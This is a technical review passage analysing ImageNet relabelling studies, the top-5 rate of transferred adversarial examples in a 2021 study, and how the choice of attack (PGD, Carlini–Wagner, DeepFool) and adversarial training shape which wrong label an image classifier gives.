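Several groups have relabelled ImageNet images or reviewed classifiers' mistakes to find out how often a "wrong" prediction is acceptable. The most recent study, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), covered the full validation set. The numbers in the last column aren't directly comparable because the studies' designs differ so much.

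| Study | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues | Crowd workers, five per task, judged labels that six models had proposed for 24,889 images | ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.1% to 82.9% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | Crowd workers chose a label for each object in 10,000 images | Over a fifth of images showed objects from several classes |
| Vasudevan and colleagues | A panel of five reviewed 676 apparent errors of one large model | 298 (44%) were correct, unclear or due to a faulty official label |
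| Peychev and colleagues | A program sorted the errors of 962 models, using earlier relabelling work | Missing labels explained up to 60% of errors |
| Volkov and colleagues | Seven trained annotators relabelled all 50,000 validation images | 12% of official labels were wrong and 33.3% of images had several valid labels |

The rise in ResNet-50's accuracy somewhat overstates how many predictions were first marked wrong and then accepted as correct in the review. Beyer and colleagues dropped 3,163 images for which no label survived the review, and these images are likely to be hard to classify.

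The 44% that Vasudevan and colleagues report is more striking than it looks, because their images already allowed several labels. The 676 predictions were the ones that earlier reviewers had rejected or never seen. One of them was "bagel" for an unbaked bagel officially labeled "dough".

The panel sorted the other 378 errors by type. In 64% of them, the model had confused two similar classes, one of which was a valid label, such as "kuvasz" and "Great Pyrenees", two large white dogs. Another 14% involved an object that has no ImageNet class of its own. For example, the model predicted "hamster" for an image with the official label "syringe" that contained a chinchilla. The prediction was unrelated to the label but sensible for the animal in the picture. Spurious correlations made up 14% of the errors, and unusual examples of a class made up 8%.

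The panel also rated severity separately from type, and judged 41% of the 378 errors "major", meaning that a person who understood the class definitions would find them obviously wrong. Since only 22% of the errors fell outside the two types that involve similar classes, some confusions between similar classes must have been major. For example, the panel counted "wall clock" and "sundial" as similar classes, but few people would mix them up. So even when a high rank correctly indicates a related meaning, people won't necessarily find the error excusable.

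Peychev and colleagues removed the predictions that additional labels justified, then measured how many of the remaining errors were confusions between similar classes, which they defined as classes an untrained person could reasonably mix up. These confusions accounted for up to 88% of the errors on organisms, but at most 50% on artifacts. A top-five label is thus a better sign of related meaning for a photograph of an animal than for one of a kitchen or a desk. ImageNet has more artifact classes (522) than organism classes (410).

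Estimates of how many images have several valid labels range from 11% to 33.3%. Volkov and colleagues attribute their high figure to the early stage of their labelling, when annotators marked every object they could find, including a pair of socks beside a fountain. The team later limited the task to objects that stand out. There's no single correct rate, because the rate depends on how small an object can be and still count.

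### Correct labels among the successful attacks

Before an attack, experimenters usually discard the images that the classifier gets wrong. This removes many images with incorrect labels but keeps those with several valid ones. Volkov and colleagues judged the official label correct for 43,964 validation images, and about 35% of these (15,279) have at least one other valid label. If the classifier predicts "ox" for the image with the barn, the image is kept. An attack that changes the prediction to "barn" then counts as a success, and it also counts towards the top-k misclassification rate if "barn" was in the top five.

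Attacks may not produce a second valid label a third of the time, even though a third of images have one. Anyone with the labels predicted after an attack could check how often this happens by looking them up in one of the relabelled sets. Reporting the valid labels separately would make the remaining top-k cases easier to interpret, because they would all be errors.

The filter can also keep an image because the classifier's prediction matches an incorrect label. Beyer and colleagues show a school bus officially labeled "passenger car". If a classifier predicts "passenger car", the image stays in the experiment, and an attack that changes the prediction to "school bus" counts as successful.

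## The 2021 study of where ImageNet adversarial examples land

The top-5 misclassification rate of about 71% mentioned earlier comes from a short paper that Ozbulak and colleagues presented at a 2021 workshop on ImageNet. They measured both the rank of the new label and its place in the class hierarchy, so readers can use their tables to check whether the two are related.

### The study that raised the question

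The adversarial examples came from an earlier project, *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, in which Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) studied whether the choice of source images affects how strong an attack appears. Many researchers pick about 1,000 images at random. When the team repeated this selection 10,000 times, the measured transfer rate varied by up to 12.5 percentage points.

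Some images are fragile. Random noise and simple contrast changes, within the same size limit as the attacks, changed the predicted label of 9,615 of the 19,025 source images on at least one model. Fragile images tend to have a close runner-up, meaning that the second-largest probability is a large fraction of the largest. In one test, the team made adversarial examples on a large vision transformer and tried them on AlexNet. 88.2% of the attacks transferred among the tenth of images with the closest runners-up, compared with 1.7% among the tenth with the most distant.

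The team also noticed that many adversarial examples received labels close in meaning to the original, such as one brown dog breed for another. They asked whether such a mistake should count as much as a self-driving car's failure to identify a person. They suggested using WordNet to study this question, and the workshop paper is the follow-up.

### Seven models and two attacks

Ozbulak and colleagues used seven classifiers. AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. ViT-Base and ViT-Large are vision transformers, a new design at the time, which cut the image into square patches and compute how the patches relate to one another. The team kept only the validation images that all seven models classified correctly, which left 19,025 of the 50,000.

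Each attack aimed at a wrong class $c$ that the team had picked at random. The first attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes the image in small steps:

$$x^{(n+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\left(x^{(n)} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x^{(n)}, c)\right)\right)$$

The loss $J$ is large when the network gives class $c$ a low probability. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ measures how the loss responds to a change in each pixel value. Each step moves every pixel value by $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the loss, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then returns any value that has moved too far to within $\varepsilon$ of its value in the source image. The team allowed 50 steps and set $\varepsilon$ to 38/255.

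The second attack, by Carlini and Wagner (CW), has no such bound on each pixel. It looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + \max\left(\max_{i \neq c} Z_i(x+\delta) - Z_c(x+\delta),\; -\kappa\right)$$

The first term is the squared L2 size of the perturbation. The second term falls as the logit of class $c$ rises relative to the others, until $c$ leads by $\kappa$, which the team set to 20. A large lead on the first model makes the example more likely to fool a second one.

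If an attack failed, the team tried another random class, up to five times. After every step they checked whether the image fooled any of the other six models, and for each of those models they saved the example with the smallest perturbation. This rule favours labels that already ranked near the top, since those need the smallest perturbations.

The randomly chosen target class matters less for the results than one might expect, because the team scored untargeted transfer, which counts any misclassification as a success. Most of the new labels in the study are side effects of pushing an image towards a different class.

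Seven models form 42 pairs of one model to attack and another to fool, so two attacks could yield up to 84 transferring examples per source image. The total was 289,244, or about 15 per image, with 173,549 from PGD and 115,695 from CW. Success varied widely between pairs. With CW, 68.4% of source images yielded an example that transferred from AlexNet to SqueezeNet, but only 1.4% yielded one that transferred from SqueezeNet to ViT-Large.

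The earlier study also used a third attack, a variant of the iterative method that adds momentum. This attack produced 535,775 transferring examples, nearly twice as many as the other two attacks combined, but the workshop paper doesn't include them.

### The rates, and a count that doesn't match

The new label was among the fooled model's top three predictions for the source image in 59.6% of cases and among its top five in 71.1%. In the other 28.9%, it ranked lower.

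The type of attack made little difference. The top-3 and top-5 rates were 59.5% and 71.5% for PGD, and 59.8% and 70.5% for CW.

The paper's text also gives the top-5 result as a count, "215,717 (approximately 71%)", but 215,717 is 74.6% of the total of 289,244. Both the preprint and the workshop version give this count. A count of 205,717, which differs only in the second digit, would be 71.1%.

The paper's other figures support the lower count, 205,717. Applying the separate top-5 rates to the number of examples from each attack gives about 205,650, which is within rounding error of that count. The higher count, 215,717, also conflicts with the rates for different kinds of object. The tables give a top-5 rate of 72.8% for the 147,621 examples made from photographs of organisms and 70.2% for the 119,957 made from photographs of artifacts, together about 191,700 top-five labels. To reach 215,717,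 the remaining 21,666 examples would have to supply about 24,000 more, which is impossible. The higher count is therefore probably a misprint and 71.1% is the rate to use, though only the original data could settle it.

### What the authors concluded

Ozbulak and colleagues wrote that the top-5 result hints that many transfer successes are "plausible misclassifications" but isn't enough evidence on its own. They therefore used the hierarchy to count intra-collection misclassifications, in which the new label belongs to the same collection as the true class.

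Of the 53,294 adversarial examples made from photographs of canines, 84.6% were classified as another canine. The rate was 71.4% for birds and 56.9% for insects. The paper concludes that a large number of untargeted successes are plausible misclassifications. The poster for the same work describes most of them as "genuine misclassifications that semantically make sense".

The table in the body of the paper covers only organisms. Results for artifacts, which make up more than half of ImageNet's classes, are in the supplementary tables. The authors note in their conclusion that errors stay within a collection more often for organisms than for artifacts, but they don't discuss what this means for the top-5 rate.

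At the broadest level, the new label stayed among organisms for 90.0% of the examples made from organisms, and among artifacts for 89.3% of those made from artifacts. Random labels would have stayed in the same branch 41% and 52% of the time, respectively. Attacks rarely changed the label from an animal to a man-made object or the reverse, which gives some support to the authors' view. But "organism" is so broad that a change from dog to beetle counts as staying within it.

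### Equal ranks, unequal collections

The narrower collections better test whether a high rank is a reliable sign of similar meaning. If it were, collections with equal top-5 rates should have roughly equal shares of errors that stay within the collection, after allowing for their size. The table below compares eight collections from the supplementary tables of Ozbulak and colleagues. The chance column gives the share of random wrong labels that would stay in the collection (129/999 for canines). The last column divides the excess over chance by the largest possible excess, so 0% means no better than random and 100% means that every error stayed in the collection.

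| Collection | Classes | Top-5 rate | Stayed in collection | Chance | Share of possible excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 75.7% | 84.6% | 12.9% | 82.3% |
| Felines | 13 | 75.9% | 51.3% | 1.2% | 50.7% |
| Crustaceans | 9 | 80.1% | 46.9% | 0.8% | 46.5% |
| Wheeled vehicles | 43 | 80.0% | 58.6% | 4.2% | 56.8% |
| Machines | 14 | 80.3% | 19.6% | 1.3% | 18.6% |
| Protective coverings | 27 | 75.7% | 12.7% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
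| Aircraft | 4 | 62.2% | 15.4% | 0.3% | 15.2% |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 63.8% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.5% |

Canines and protective coverings have the same top-5 rate, 75.7%, but 84.6% of the errors on canines stayed in their collection, compared with only 12.7% of the errors on protective coverings. The top-5 rates alone would make the two sets of errors look equally mild.

There are nearly five times as many canine classes, which explains part of this gap but can't explain most of it. There are half as many feline classes as protective covering classes, yet feline errors stayed in their collection four times as often as protective covering errors, again with almost the same top-5 rate. Crustaceans and machines differ in a similar way.

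A simple ratio to chance would be misleading here because it makes canines and protective coverings look alike, although their maximum possible ratios differ widely. Canine errors stayed within the category 6.6 times as often as random labels would, and the maximum is 7.7, when every error is another canine. Errors on protective coverings stayed within their category 4.9 times as often as random labels would, and the maximum is 38.

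Mechanisms are the extreme case, with a top-5 rate of 63.8% but only 45 of 2,814 new labels naming another mechanism. Choosing labels at random would have given about 31. A few unusual photographs could account for the difference, since one source image can supply many examples.

The comparison gives the same result within each attack. For CW, protective coverings have a higher top-5 rate than canines (77.4% against 73.5%) but a lower share that stayed in the collection (11.4% against 83.2%).

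Across the collections in the tables, the top-5 rate ranges only from about 60% to 80%, while the share of errors that stay inside ranges from under 2% to over 90%. The top-5 rate varies too little to predict that share.

The tables give the two rates separately and don't report how many new labels were both in the top five and in the same collection, but the rates do limit the possible overlap. For protective coverings, at most 12.7% of the examples can have met both conditions, so at least five in six of the new labels in the top five came from another collection. For mechanisms, at least 97% did. For canines, by contrast, at least four in five of the new labels in the top five were also canines.

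The top-5 rate also leaves out some near misses among the canines. The share of canine examples misclassified as another canine is 8.9 percentage points higher than their top-5 rate, so at least 8.9% of the canine examples received another canine label from outside the top five.

### Comparing the fooled models

Comparing the results for each fooled model provides another test, which the size of the collection cannot affect because the collection is the same for every model. The next table gives the canine results. Its second column gives the total number of examples that transferred to each model, from all kinds of source image.

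| Fooled model | All transferring examples | Canines: top-5 rate | Canines: stayed in collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 44,854 | 87.7% | 81.7% |
| SqueezeNet | 82,519 | 76.5% | 80.2% |
| VGG-16 | 50,092 | 71.3% | 85.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 33,255 | 74.2% | 87.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 34,169 | 79.9% | 91.0% |
| ViT-Base | 26,648 | 64.0% | 85.7% |
| ViT-Large | 17,707 | 68.3% | 88.4% |

AlexNet has the highest top-5 rate by a wide margin, but its errors left the canine collection more often than those of any other model except SqueezeNet. ViT-Large has the second-lowest top-5 rate and the second-highest share of errors that stayed inside the collection. Anyone who used the top-5 rate to find the model with the mildest mistakes on dogs would have chosen AlexNet, which ranks second to last by the hierarchy.

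One possible explanation is that AlexNet, a much weaker classifier, has less closely related classes in its top five. At least 6% of its canine examples moved to a top-five class that wasn't a canine. For ViT-Base, the indicator fails mainly in the other direction, since at least 22% of the canine examples received a canine label from outside the top five.

Birds show the same disagreement more strongly. AlexNet's top-5 rate for birds was 85.1%, compared with 74.4% for ResNet-50, but 71.1% of AlexNet's bird errors were other birds, compared with 83.3% of ResNet-50's. (The models were not fooled by the same images, so some of these differences may come from the images and not the models.)

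### Is the rank wrong, or the hierarchy?

These comparisons treat the collections as a fair standard of meaning, and there are two ways to read the mismatch for artifacts.

On one reading, rank is a poor measure of similarity in meaning. Classes rank near the top for a helmet or a radiator because they look similar or tend to appear in the same photographs, even though they differ from it in meaning. The previous section's evidence on ordinary images fits this reading, as do examples from other papers. Filus and colleagues found that networks link "coral reef" with "rock beauty", a fish that lives on reefs, and "robin" with "stage". *GSBA$^K$*, a 2025 paper on a top-k attack, lists the five likeliest classes for one attacked image as leatherback turtle, loggerhead, amphibian, speedboat and conch. In ImageNet, "amphibian" is an amphibious vehicle, so the list mixes two turtles, two vehicles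 and a seashell, which have little in common except water.

Mopuri and colleagues ran DeepFool against GoogLeNet on 800 photographs of dogs and found that some of the new labels were far from the original ones in meaning but shared visual patterns with them. They note that a classifier learns about its classes only from images, so it has no other basis for telling them apart. They add that such cases were not very common, but the photographs were all of dogs, for which a closely related class is nearly always available.

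On the other reading, the hierarchy is at fault. WordNet groups animals largely by ancestry, and related animals tend to look alike. But it groups many artifacts by use, so a thatched roof and a breastplate are both protective coverings. If an attack changed the label of a photograph of a thatched barn from "thatch" to "barn", the new label would fall outside the collection even though it described the photograph well. A change to "breastplate" would count as staying inside.

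More oddly, the study's tables list wheeled vehicles under "container", next to vessels, presumably because a vehicle holds passengers or cargo. A bus mislabelled as a drinking vessel would therefore be an intra-collection error for containers. Some classes belong to several collections, so the four main groups of artifacts in the tables total 563 classes, although there are only 522 artifact classes.

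The results for wheeled vehicles favour this second reading. Wheeled vehicles are artifacts, but they share visible parts, and 58.6% of their errors stayed within the collection, close to the 62.8% for reptiles, a collection of similar size. The low rates come mostly from collections defined by function, such as equipment (20.7%) and implements (22.2%), so classifiers don't simply confuse artifacts at random.

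Both readings are probably partly right, but the published rates can't show how much each contributes. Of the 6,021 adversarial examples made from protective coverings, 5,255 were classified outside that collection, and a reviewer could look at the new labels for a sample of these to judge how many named something similar. If most did, the hierarchy would be the weaker measure, but if most were unrelated to the object, the top-5 rate would be less trustworthy.

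The 71.1% can't be taken as the share of errors that are near misses. For animals, the claim that most errors are plausible has good support from the hierarchy rather than from this figure, but for artifacts it depends on a judgment that the study didn't make.

### What the average is made of

The examples behind the overall rate are spread unevenly across networks. SqueezeNet, the smallest network in the study, and AlexNet, the oldest, account for 44% of them. The two vision transformers account for only 15%, and their top-5 rates are lower, between 56% and 63% for both organisms and artifacts. About two thirds of the examples that fooled one transformer came from the other, so the study provides little evidence of how transformers respond to attacks computed on convolutional networks.

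Fragile images also account for a disproportionate share of the transferring examples. In the test by Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues with ViT-Large and AlexNet, 75.1% of the PGD attacks transferred for the quarter of images with the closest runners-up, compared with 34.2% for all images, so that quarter supplied about 55% of the transferring examples. A small perturbation is most likely to produce the runner-up label when the runner-up is close behind, so counting every example equally probably raises the top-5 rate. Computing the rate for each source image and then averaging those rates would show by how much.

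The study used only photographs that were easy enough for all seven models, including AlexNet, to classify, which removed 62% of the validation set. This filter kept 66% of the bird photographs but only 30% of those of protective coverings. The remaining photographs are likely to be clear, typical views of their class, and the top five predictions for a cluttered photograph may be quite different.

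The PGD bound of 38/255 is more than twice the common limit of 16/255. The researchers chose it to obtain many transferring examples. Most of the perturbations were probably well below the bound, because the team saved the smallest one that worked. For examples that transferred from ViT-Large to AlexNet, the average perturbation was 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 20/255. That is still above the common limit, so the misclassification rates may not hold for weaker attacks.

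### Has anyone repeated it?

No one appears to have repeated the study on classifiers from 2025 or 2026. Its "recent" models are now more than five years old, and the two transformers had low top-5 rates, so the 71% figure may no longer apply.

*On the reversibility of adversarial attacks* (2022) contains the closest independent count. Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues attacked three networks trained on Places365, a dataset of photographs in 365 classes of scene. They computed each attack directly on the network it was meant to fool, rather than transferring it from another. With an untargeted version of the fast method, the new label had ranked second to fifth before the attack for 58.2% of the adversarial examples on AlexNet, 70.4% on ResNet-18 and 73.9% on ResNet-50. Random labels would give 1.1%. With DeepFool, the rates were above 90% on all three networks.

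Li and colleagues studied whether someone who sees only the new label could guess the old one. They didn't measure how similar the two labels are in meaning. Using a different dataset and different attacks, they confirm that untargeted attacks tend to produce labels that the model ranked highly for the source image. But AlexNet has the lowest rate of their three networks under the fast method and the highest of the seven in the 2021 study. A difference in top-5 rates between two models may therefore depend on the attack and the dataset as much as on the models.

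More recent work measures class similarity with the WordNet hierarchy instead of inferring it from the classifier's ranking. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) uses WordNet to pick the most and least similar target class for each true class before the attack begins. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) uses the WordNet distance between two classes as one way to weight how serious a perturbation is. Both approaches inherit WordNet's odd grouping of artifacts.

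## How the choice of attack sets the rank of the wrong label

How an attack arrives at its new label helps explain the conflicting top-5 rates for AlexNet. Small changes to a photograph lead to different wrong labels depending on their direction, which the attack algorithm determines. A top-k rate therefore depends as much on the attack as on the model.

### Rank order and distance order

The effect is easiest to see in a linear classifier, where each class's logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, $z_j(x) = w_j \cdot x + b_j$. Suppose the classifier labels image $x$ as class $y$. To reach class $j$, a perturbation $r$ has to close the gap between the two logits:

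$$(w_j - w_y) \cdot r \;\ge\; z_y(x) - z_j(x)$$

For a perturbation of a given L2 length, the left side is largest when $r$ points in the same direction as $w_j - w_y$, and it then equals the length of $r$ times the length of $w_j - w_y$. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary with class $j$ therefore has length

$$d_j = \frac{z_y(x) - z_j(x)}{\|w_y - w_j\|_2}$$

The rank depends only on the numerator. The denominator, the norm of the weight difference, measures how fast the gap can close as the image changes. In this invented case the two orders disagree:

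| Class | Logit | Gap to the true class | Norm of the weight difference | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True class | 10 | | | |
| A | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |

If class A ranks second but the nearest boundary belongs to class B, which ranks third, an attack that finds the smallest perturbation will change the label to B.

Similar classes are especially likely to cause this reversal. They tend to have similar weights, so the norm of the difference is small and the gap closes slowly. The three-feature husky classifier from earlier is an extreme example. Malamute trails husky by only 0.8, but the norm of their weight difference is 0.45, which puts the malamute boundary at a distance of 1.79. Airliner trails by 6.0 with a norm of 5.68, so its boundary is only 1.06 away. The smallest change to the features turns the husky into an airliner, mostly by adding "metal wings".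 (A real attacker changes pixels and can't set the features so freely.)

A lower-ranked class is nearer than the runner-up only if its norm exceeds the runner-up's by a greater factor than its gap does. If the runner-up trails by 0.5 and another class by 4, the other class needs a norm more than eight times the runner-up's. Reversals should therefore be rare when the runner-up is close behind the first class, and more common when several classes trail by similar amounts.

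The nearest class also depends on how the attacker measures the size of the perturbation. For an L-infinity bound, the distance to a class is its score gap divided by the sum of the absolute weight differences. Suppose class C trails the true class by 2.0 and its weights differ from the true class's by 2 at a single pixel, while class D trails by 2.1 and its weights differ by 0.8 at each of four pixels. The classes' ranks are the same under either measure, but C is nearer in L2 distance (1.0 against 1.3) and D is nearer in L-infinity distance (0.66 against 1.0).

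### Attacks that stop at the nearest boundary

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) extended the distance formula to real networks, which aren't linear. At each step, the algorithm replaces the weight vectors with the gradients of the logits, which describe how the network responds to very small changes to the current image. It computes the distance to every class boundary, moves the image to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes. A final overshoot of 2% carries the image across the boundary.

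The resulting perturbations are tiny. On GoogLeNet, their L2 length averaged 0.19% of the image's, compared with 4.7% for the fast method when Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set it just strong enough to make the network misclassify 90% of the images.

Mopuri and colleagues tested DeepFool on 10,000 images and four networks, and found that it never pushed the old label below rank 3. In almost every case it swapped the top two classes. In practice, the nearest boundary nearly always belongs to a class at the top of the ranking, so the airliner in the husky example is an exaggeration. Li and colleagues' top-5 rates of over 90% for DeepFool fit this pattern.

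An attack like DeepFool is almost guaranteed to have a high top-5 rate, whatever the classes mean. In one DeepFool example from Mopuri and colleagues, the original and new labels are brain coral and jackfruit, which share a bumpy surface, and the new label had ranked second before the attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues illustrate their own DeepFool paper with an image of a whale that is misclassified as a turtle.

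### Attacks that maximise a loss

Ozbulak and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD) to lower the loss for a chosen class. The untargeted version raises a loss instead, usually the cross-entropy, $J = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the true class or the old label. For a linear classifier its gradient is

$$\nabla_x J = \sum_{j \ne y} p_j\,(w_j - w_y)$$

The gradient moves the image towards each wrong class in proportion to that class's current probability. In the husky example, malamute is about 180 times as probable as airliner, which more than makes up for its smaller weight difference. An attack that follows this gradient changes the label to malamute. Each step raises malamute's probability, so the next step moves the image towards malamute more strongly.

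Most L-infinity attacks use only the sign of the gradient and change every input by the same amount, which discards the relative sizes of the gradient's components. In the husky example, lowering "thick fur" and "pointed ears" and raising "metal wings" produces "airliner" again once each has changed by 0.71. So the same classifier and photograph can give a new label that ranked second or last, depending only on how the attack takes its steps.

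Ganeshan and colleagues measured how much the choice of loss matters on real networks. They ran PGD with three losses and compared the results with those of their own attack, FDA, which disrupts the network's internal features. At every layer, FDA weakens activations that are above the local average and strengthens the rest. All four attacks used an L-infinity bound of 4 and five steps. The table gives the mean ranks for VGG-16 and for PNASNet-Large, a state-of-the-art network at the time.

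| Goal of the attack | VGG-16: New Label's Old Rank | VGG-16: Old Label's New Rank | PNASNet: New Label's Old Rank | PNASNet: Old Label's New Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the old label's cross-entropy | 57 | 308 | 124 | 336 |
| Put the strongest rival ahead of the old label | 6 | 29 | 59 | 71 |
| Reach the least likely class | 540 | 218 | 319 | 119 |
| Disrupt the features (FDA) | 433 | 455 | 474 | 512 |

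All four attacks fooled VGG-16 on more than 93% of the images, so their fooling rates differ little. But the wrong label's average rank before the attack varies from 6 to 540 across the four attacks. This average also depends on the network. With the strongest-rival loss, it is 6 on VGG-16 and 59 on PNASNet.

The cross-entropy attack shows why the two ranks need separate measures. It tends to produce a fairly plausible new label, then keeps lowering the old label's probability, which drops it hundreds of places in the ranking. The strongest-rival loss compares only two classes at a time, so nothing in it pushes the old label below the others.

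Kurakin and colleagues introduced the least-likely target because the class that a well-trained classifier ranks last is usually very different from the true one. In the VGG-16 results, however, the attack often missed this target. The average old rank of the new labels was 540, but it would have been about 1,000 if the attack had always succeeded. Since every new label had ranked second or lower, at most 54% of the misclassified images reached the least likely class. On PNASNet the limit is 32%. The other misclassified images received a different wrong label on the way to the target, which may have ranked much higher.

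Because a few extreme ranks can dominate an average, none of these figures can be converted into a top-5 rate.

### How far the old label falls

Mopuri and colleagues compared attacks by computing the fooling rate at rank K for K from 1 to 100 and measuring the area under the curve. The area presumably ranges from 0 to about 1, where 1 would mean that every old label fell below rank 100. Most of the attacks had an L-infinity bound of 10, but DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack have no such bound.

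| Attack | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast method | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| PGD | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Least-likely class | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| DeepFool | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Universal perturbation | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Universal, computed without photographs | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.29 |

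Which network looks more robust also depends on the attack. Under the fast method, the area is much smaller on GoogLeNet than on CaffeNet, but under PGD it is slightly larger. Part of the fast method's low score on ResNet-152 may come from failed attacks, because the measure counts every image, and an image that keeps its original top label adds nothing to the area.

The 0.02 for the Carlini–Wagner attack is for one variant, which Mopuri and colleagues chose with perturbations about as large as those of the other attacks. When they raised its learning rate, which controls how far the search moves at each step, the attack scored higher on all their measures, but the highest settings visibly distorted the images.

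Universal perturbations show most clearly that how far the old label falls can be a poor guide to the new label's meaning. They push the old label down much less than PGD does, yet Mopuri and colleagues found that their new labels were generally further from the old ones in WordNet than those of attacks tailored to each image. A universal perturbation tends to produce the same few labels whatever the photograph shows. Its labels are further away even though the usual algorithm builds the perturbation from DeepFool steps, adding them up over many images and trimming the sum to the size limit.

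### Size, stopping rule and transfer

A larger perturbation can change both ranks, but how much depends on the loss. Ganeshan and colleagues tested this on a network trained to resist attacks, raising the L-infinity bound from 8 to 16 and the number of steps from five to ten. With the cross-entropy loss, New Label's Old Rank rose from 22 to 42 and Old Label's New Rank from 78 to 302. With the strongest-rival loss, they rose only from 11 to 12 and from 11 to 15, respectively. Because the bound and the number of steps changed together, the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

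The stopping rule also affects the old label's rank. DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, but many iterative attacks run for a fixed number of steps. At a bound of 16, the iterative methods of Kurakin and colleagues took 20 steps regardless of when the label changed. In the husky example, the label becomes "airliner" at a distance of 1.06. If the attack continues in the same direction, husky stays in second place until a distance of about 5.05, where it drops below malamute. Both classes lose evidence along the way, but husky loses it faster, so a long attack can lower the old label's rank without changing the new label. A longer attack may also pass through one wrong label and finish on another, so researchers who publish a top-k rate should state which one they recorded.

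Transfer changes the picture again, because the perturbation no longer heads for the nearest boundary of the network that it fools. If $u$ is the direction of the perturbation (with length 1), the second network's boundary with class $j$ lies at a distance of

$$\frac{z_y(x) - z_j(x)}{(w_j - w_y) \cdot u}$$

along that direction, provided that the denominator is positive. If it isn't, the perturbation never closes the gap. The denominator can't exceed the norm in the earlier formula, and it is usually much smaller for a direction that comes from another network.

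Classes A and B in the first table have gaps of 2 and 3. If a transferred perturbation closes A's gap at a rate of 0.5 and B's at 0.4, it reaches A at a distance of 4 and B at 7.5. The new label is then A, although a direct attack would have produced B. A small gap gives a class a larger advantage when the perturbation isn't aimed at any particular class of the second network, which should favor high-ranked labels. This is a geometric argument, not a measured result.

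The 2021 study by Ozbulak and colleagues fits the argument. Because the targets were random, attacks that reached them would have had a top-5 misclassification rate of only about 0.4% on the attacked network, compared with 71% on the networks the examples transferred to. Saving the smallest successful perturbation probably widened the gap. Transfer may also explain why the study's PGD and Carlini–Wagner results were so similar, even though the two attacks differ widely when run directly on a network.

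### Networks trained to resist attacks

In adversarial training, the network learns from correctly labeled adversarial examples computed during training. Networks trained this way still make mistakes under attack, but the mistakes follow a clearer pattern.

Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, looked for the cause in the networks' weights. They removed the nonlinear parts of each network, which left one weight vector per class, and compared the vectors' directions. In adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10, the vectors of the six animal classes pointed in similar directions, as did those of the four vehicle classes, while animals and vehicles pointed in nearly opposite directions. Networks with ordinary training showed no such clear division. Removing the nonlinear parts changes a network a great deal, so they also trained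 a classifier that was linear from the start, and found the same clustering.

The distance formula shows how this could keep errors within a group. Suppose all weight vectors have length 1, there are no constants, and a photograph gives "cat" a logit of 3. If the truck vector points in the opposite direction to the cat vector, its logit is −3. The gap is then 6 and the norm 2, so the truck boundary is at a distance of 3. If the dog vector has a cosine of 0.9 with the cat vector and "dog" has a logit of 2.5, the gap is 0.5 and the norm 0.45, so the dog boundary is at a distance of 1.1. The dog boundary is nearer even though the gap between "cat" and "dog" closes more slowly per unit of distance.

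Attacks on a ResNet-18 supported this. Under PGD with a bound of 8/255, the success rate for changing a prediction from a vehicle to an animal fell almost to zero on the adversarially trained version. However, CIFAR-10 has so few classes that a random wrong label for an animal would be another animal 56% of the time, and a bird misclassified as a frog counts as staying in its group.

In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) examined six datasets, including CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and also found that classes with similar meanings were easier to confuse. On STL-10, another set of ten animal and vehicle classes, the network almost never mistook dogs for trucks. But on a dataset of photographed house numbers, it often confused 6 with 8, which are similar in shape but not particularly related in meaning.

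Shared backgrounds also matter. Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, attacked 19 robust CIFAR-10 networks and found that the errors of the best 17 fell mainly on a few pairs of classes. Some pairs had related meanings, such as cat and dog or car and truck, but others mostly shared a background, such as plane and ship, deer and frog, or deer and bird. These pairs all lie within the two broad groups that Bai and colleagues used, so an attack that stays within a group may exploit either a similar background, such as sky or grass, or a likeness between the objects.

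The concentration on a few pairs comes partly from the attack. Schwinn and colleagues designed a loss, Jitter, which adds random noise to the network's outputs at each step so that the attack explores more directions. On one network, they compared it with an established loss that had never changed the label of a car or a truck. Jitter produced a wider range of class changes and lowered the network's accuracy under attack from 51.3% to 47.9%. They recorded only whether each class change happened at least once, so rare errors count as much as common ones.

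An overall rate also depends on which classes the attack succeeds against. Tian and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 network with standard adversarial training kept 71.6% accuracy on cars under PGD but only 25.3% on cats, so cats contributed 2.6 times as many errors as cars. A stronger attack can change each class's share of the errors. They modified PGD to exploit vulnerable classes, and on one defended network this lowered accuracy on deer from 47.9% to 23.0% but on cars only from 79.3% to 71.8%. Deer therefore counted for more in any figure averaged over the errors, even though the network was the same.

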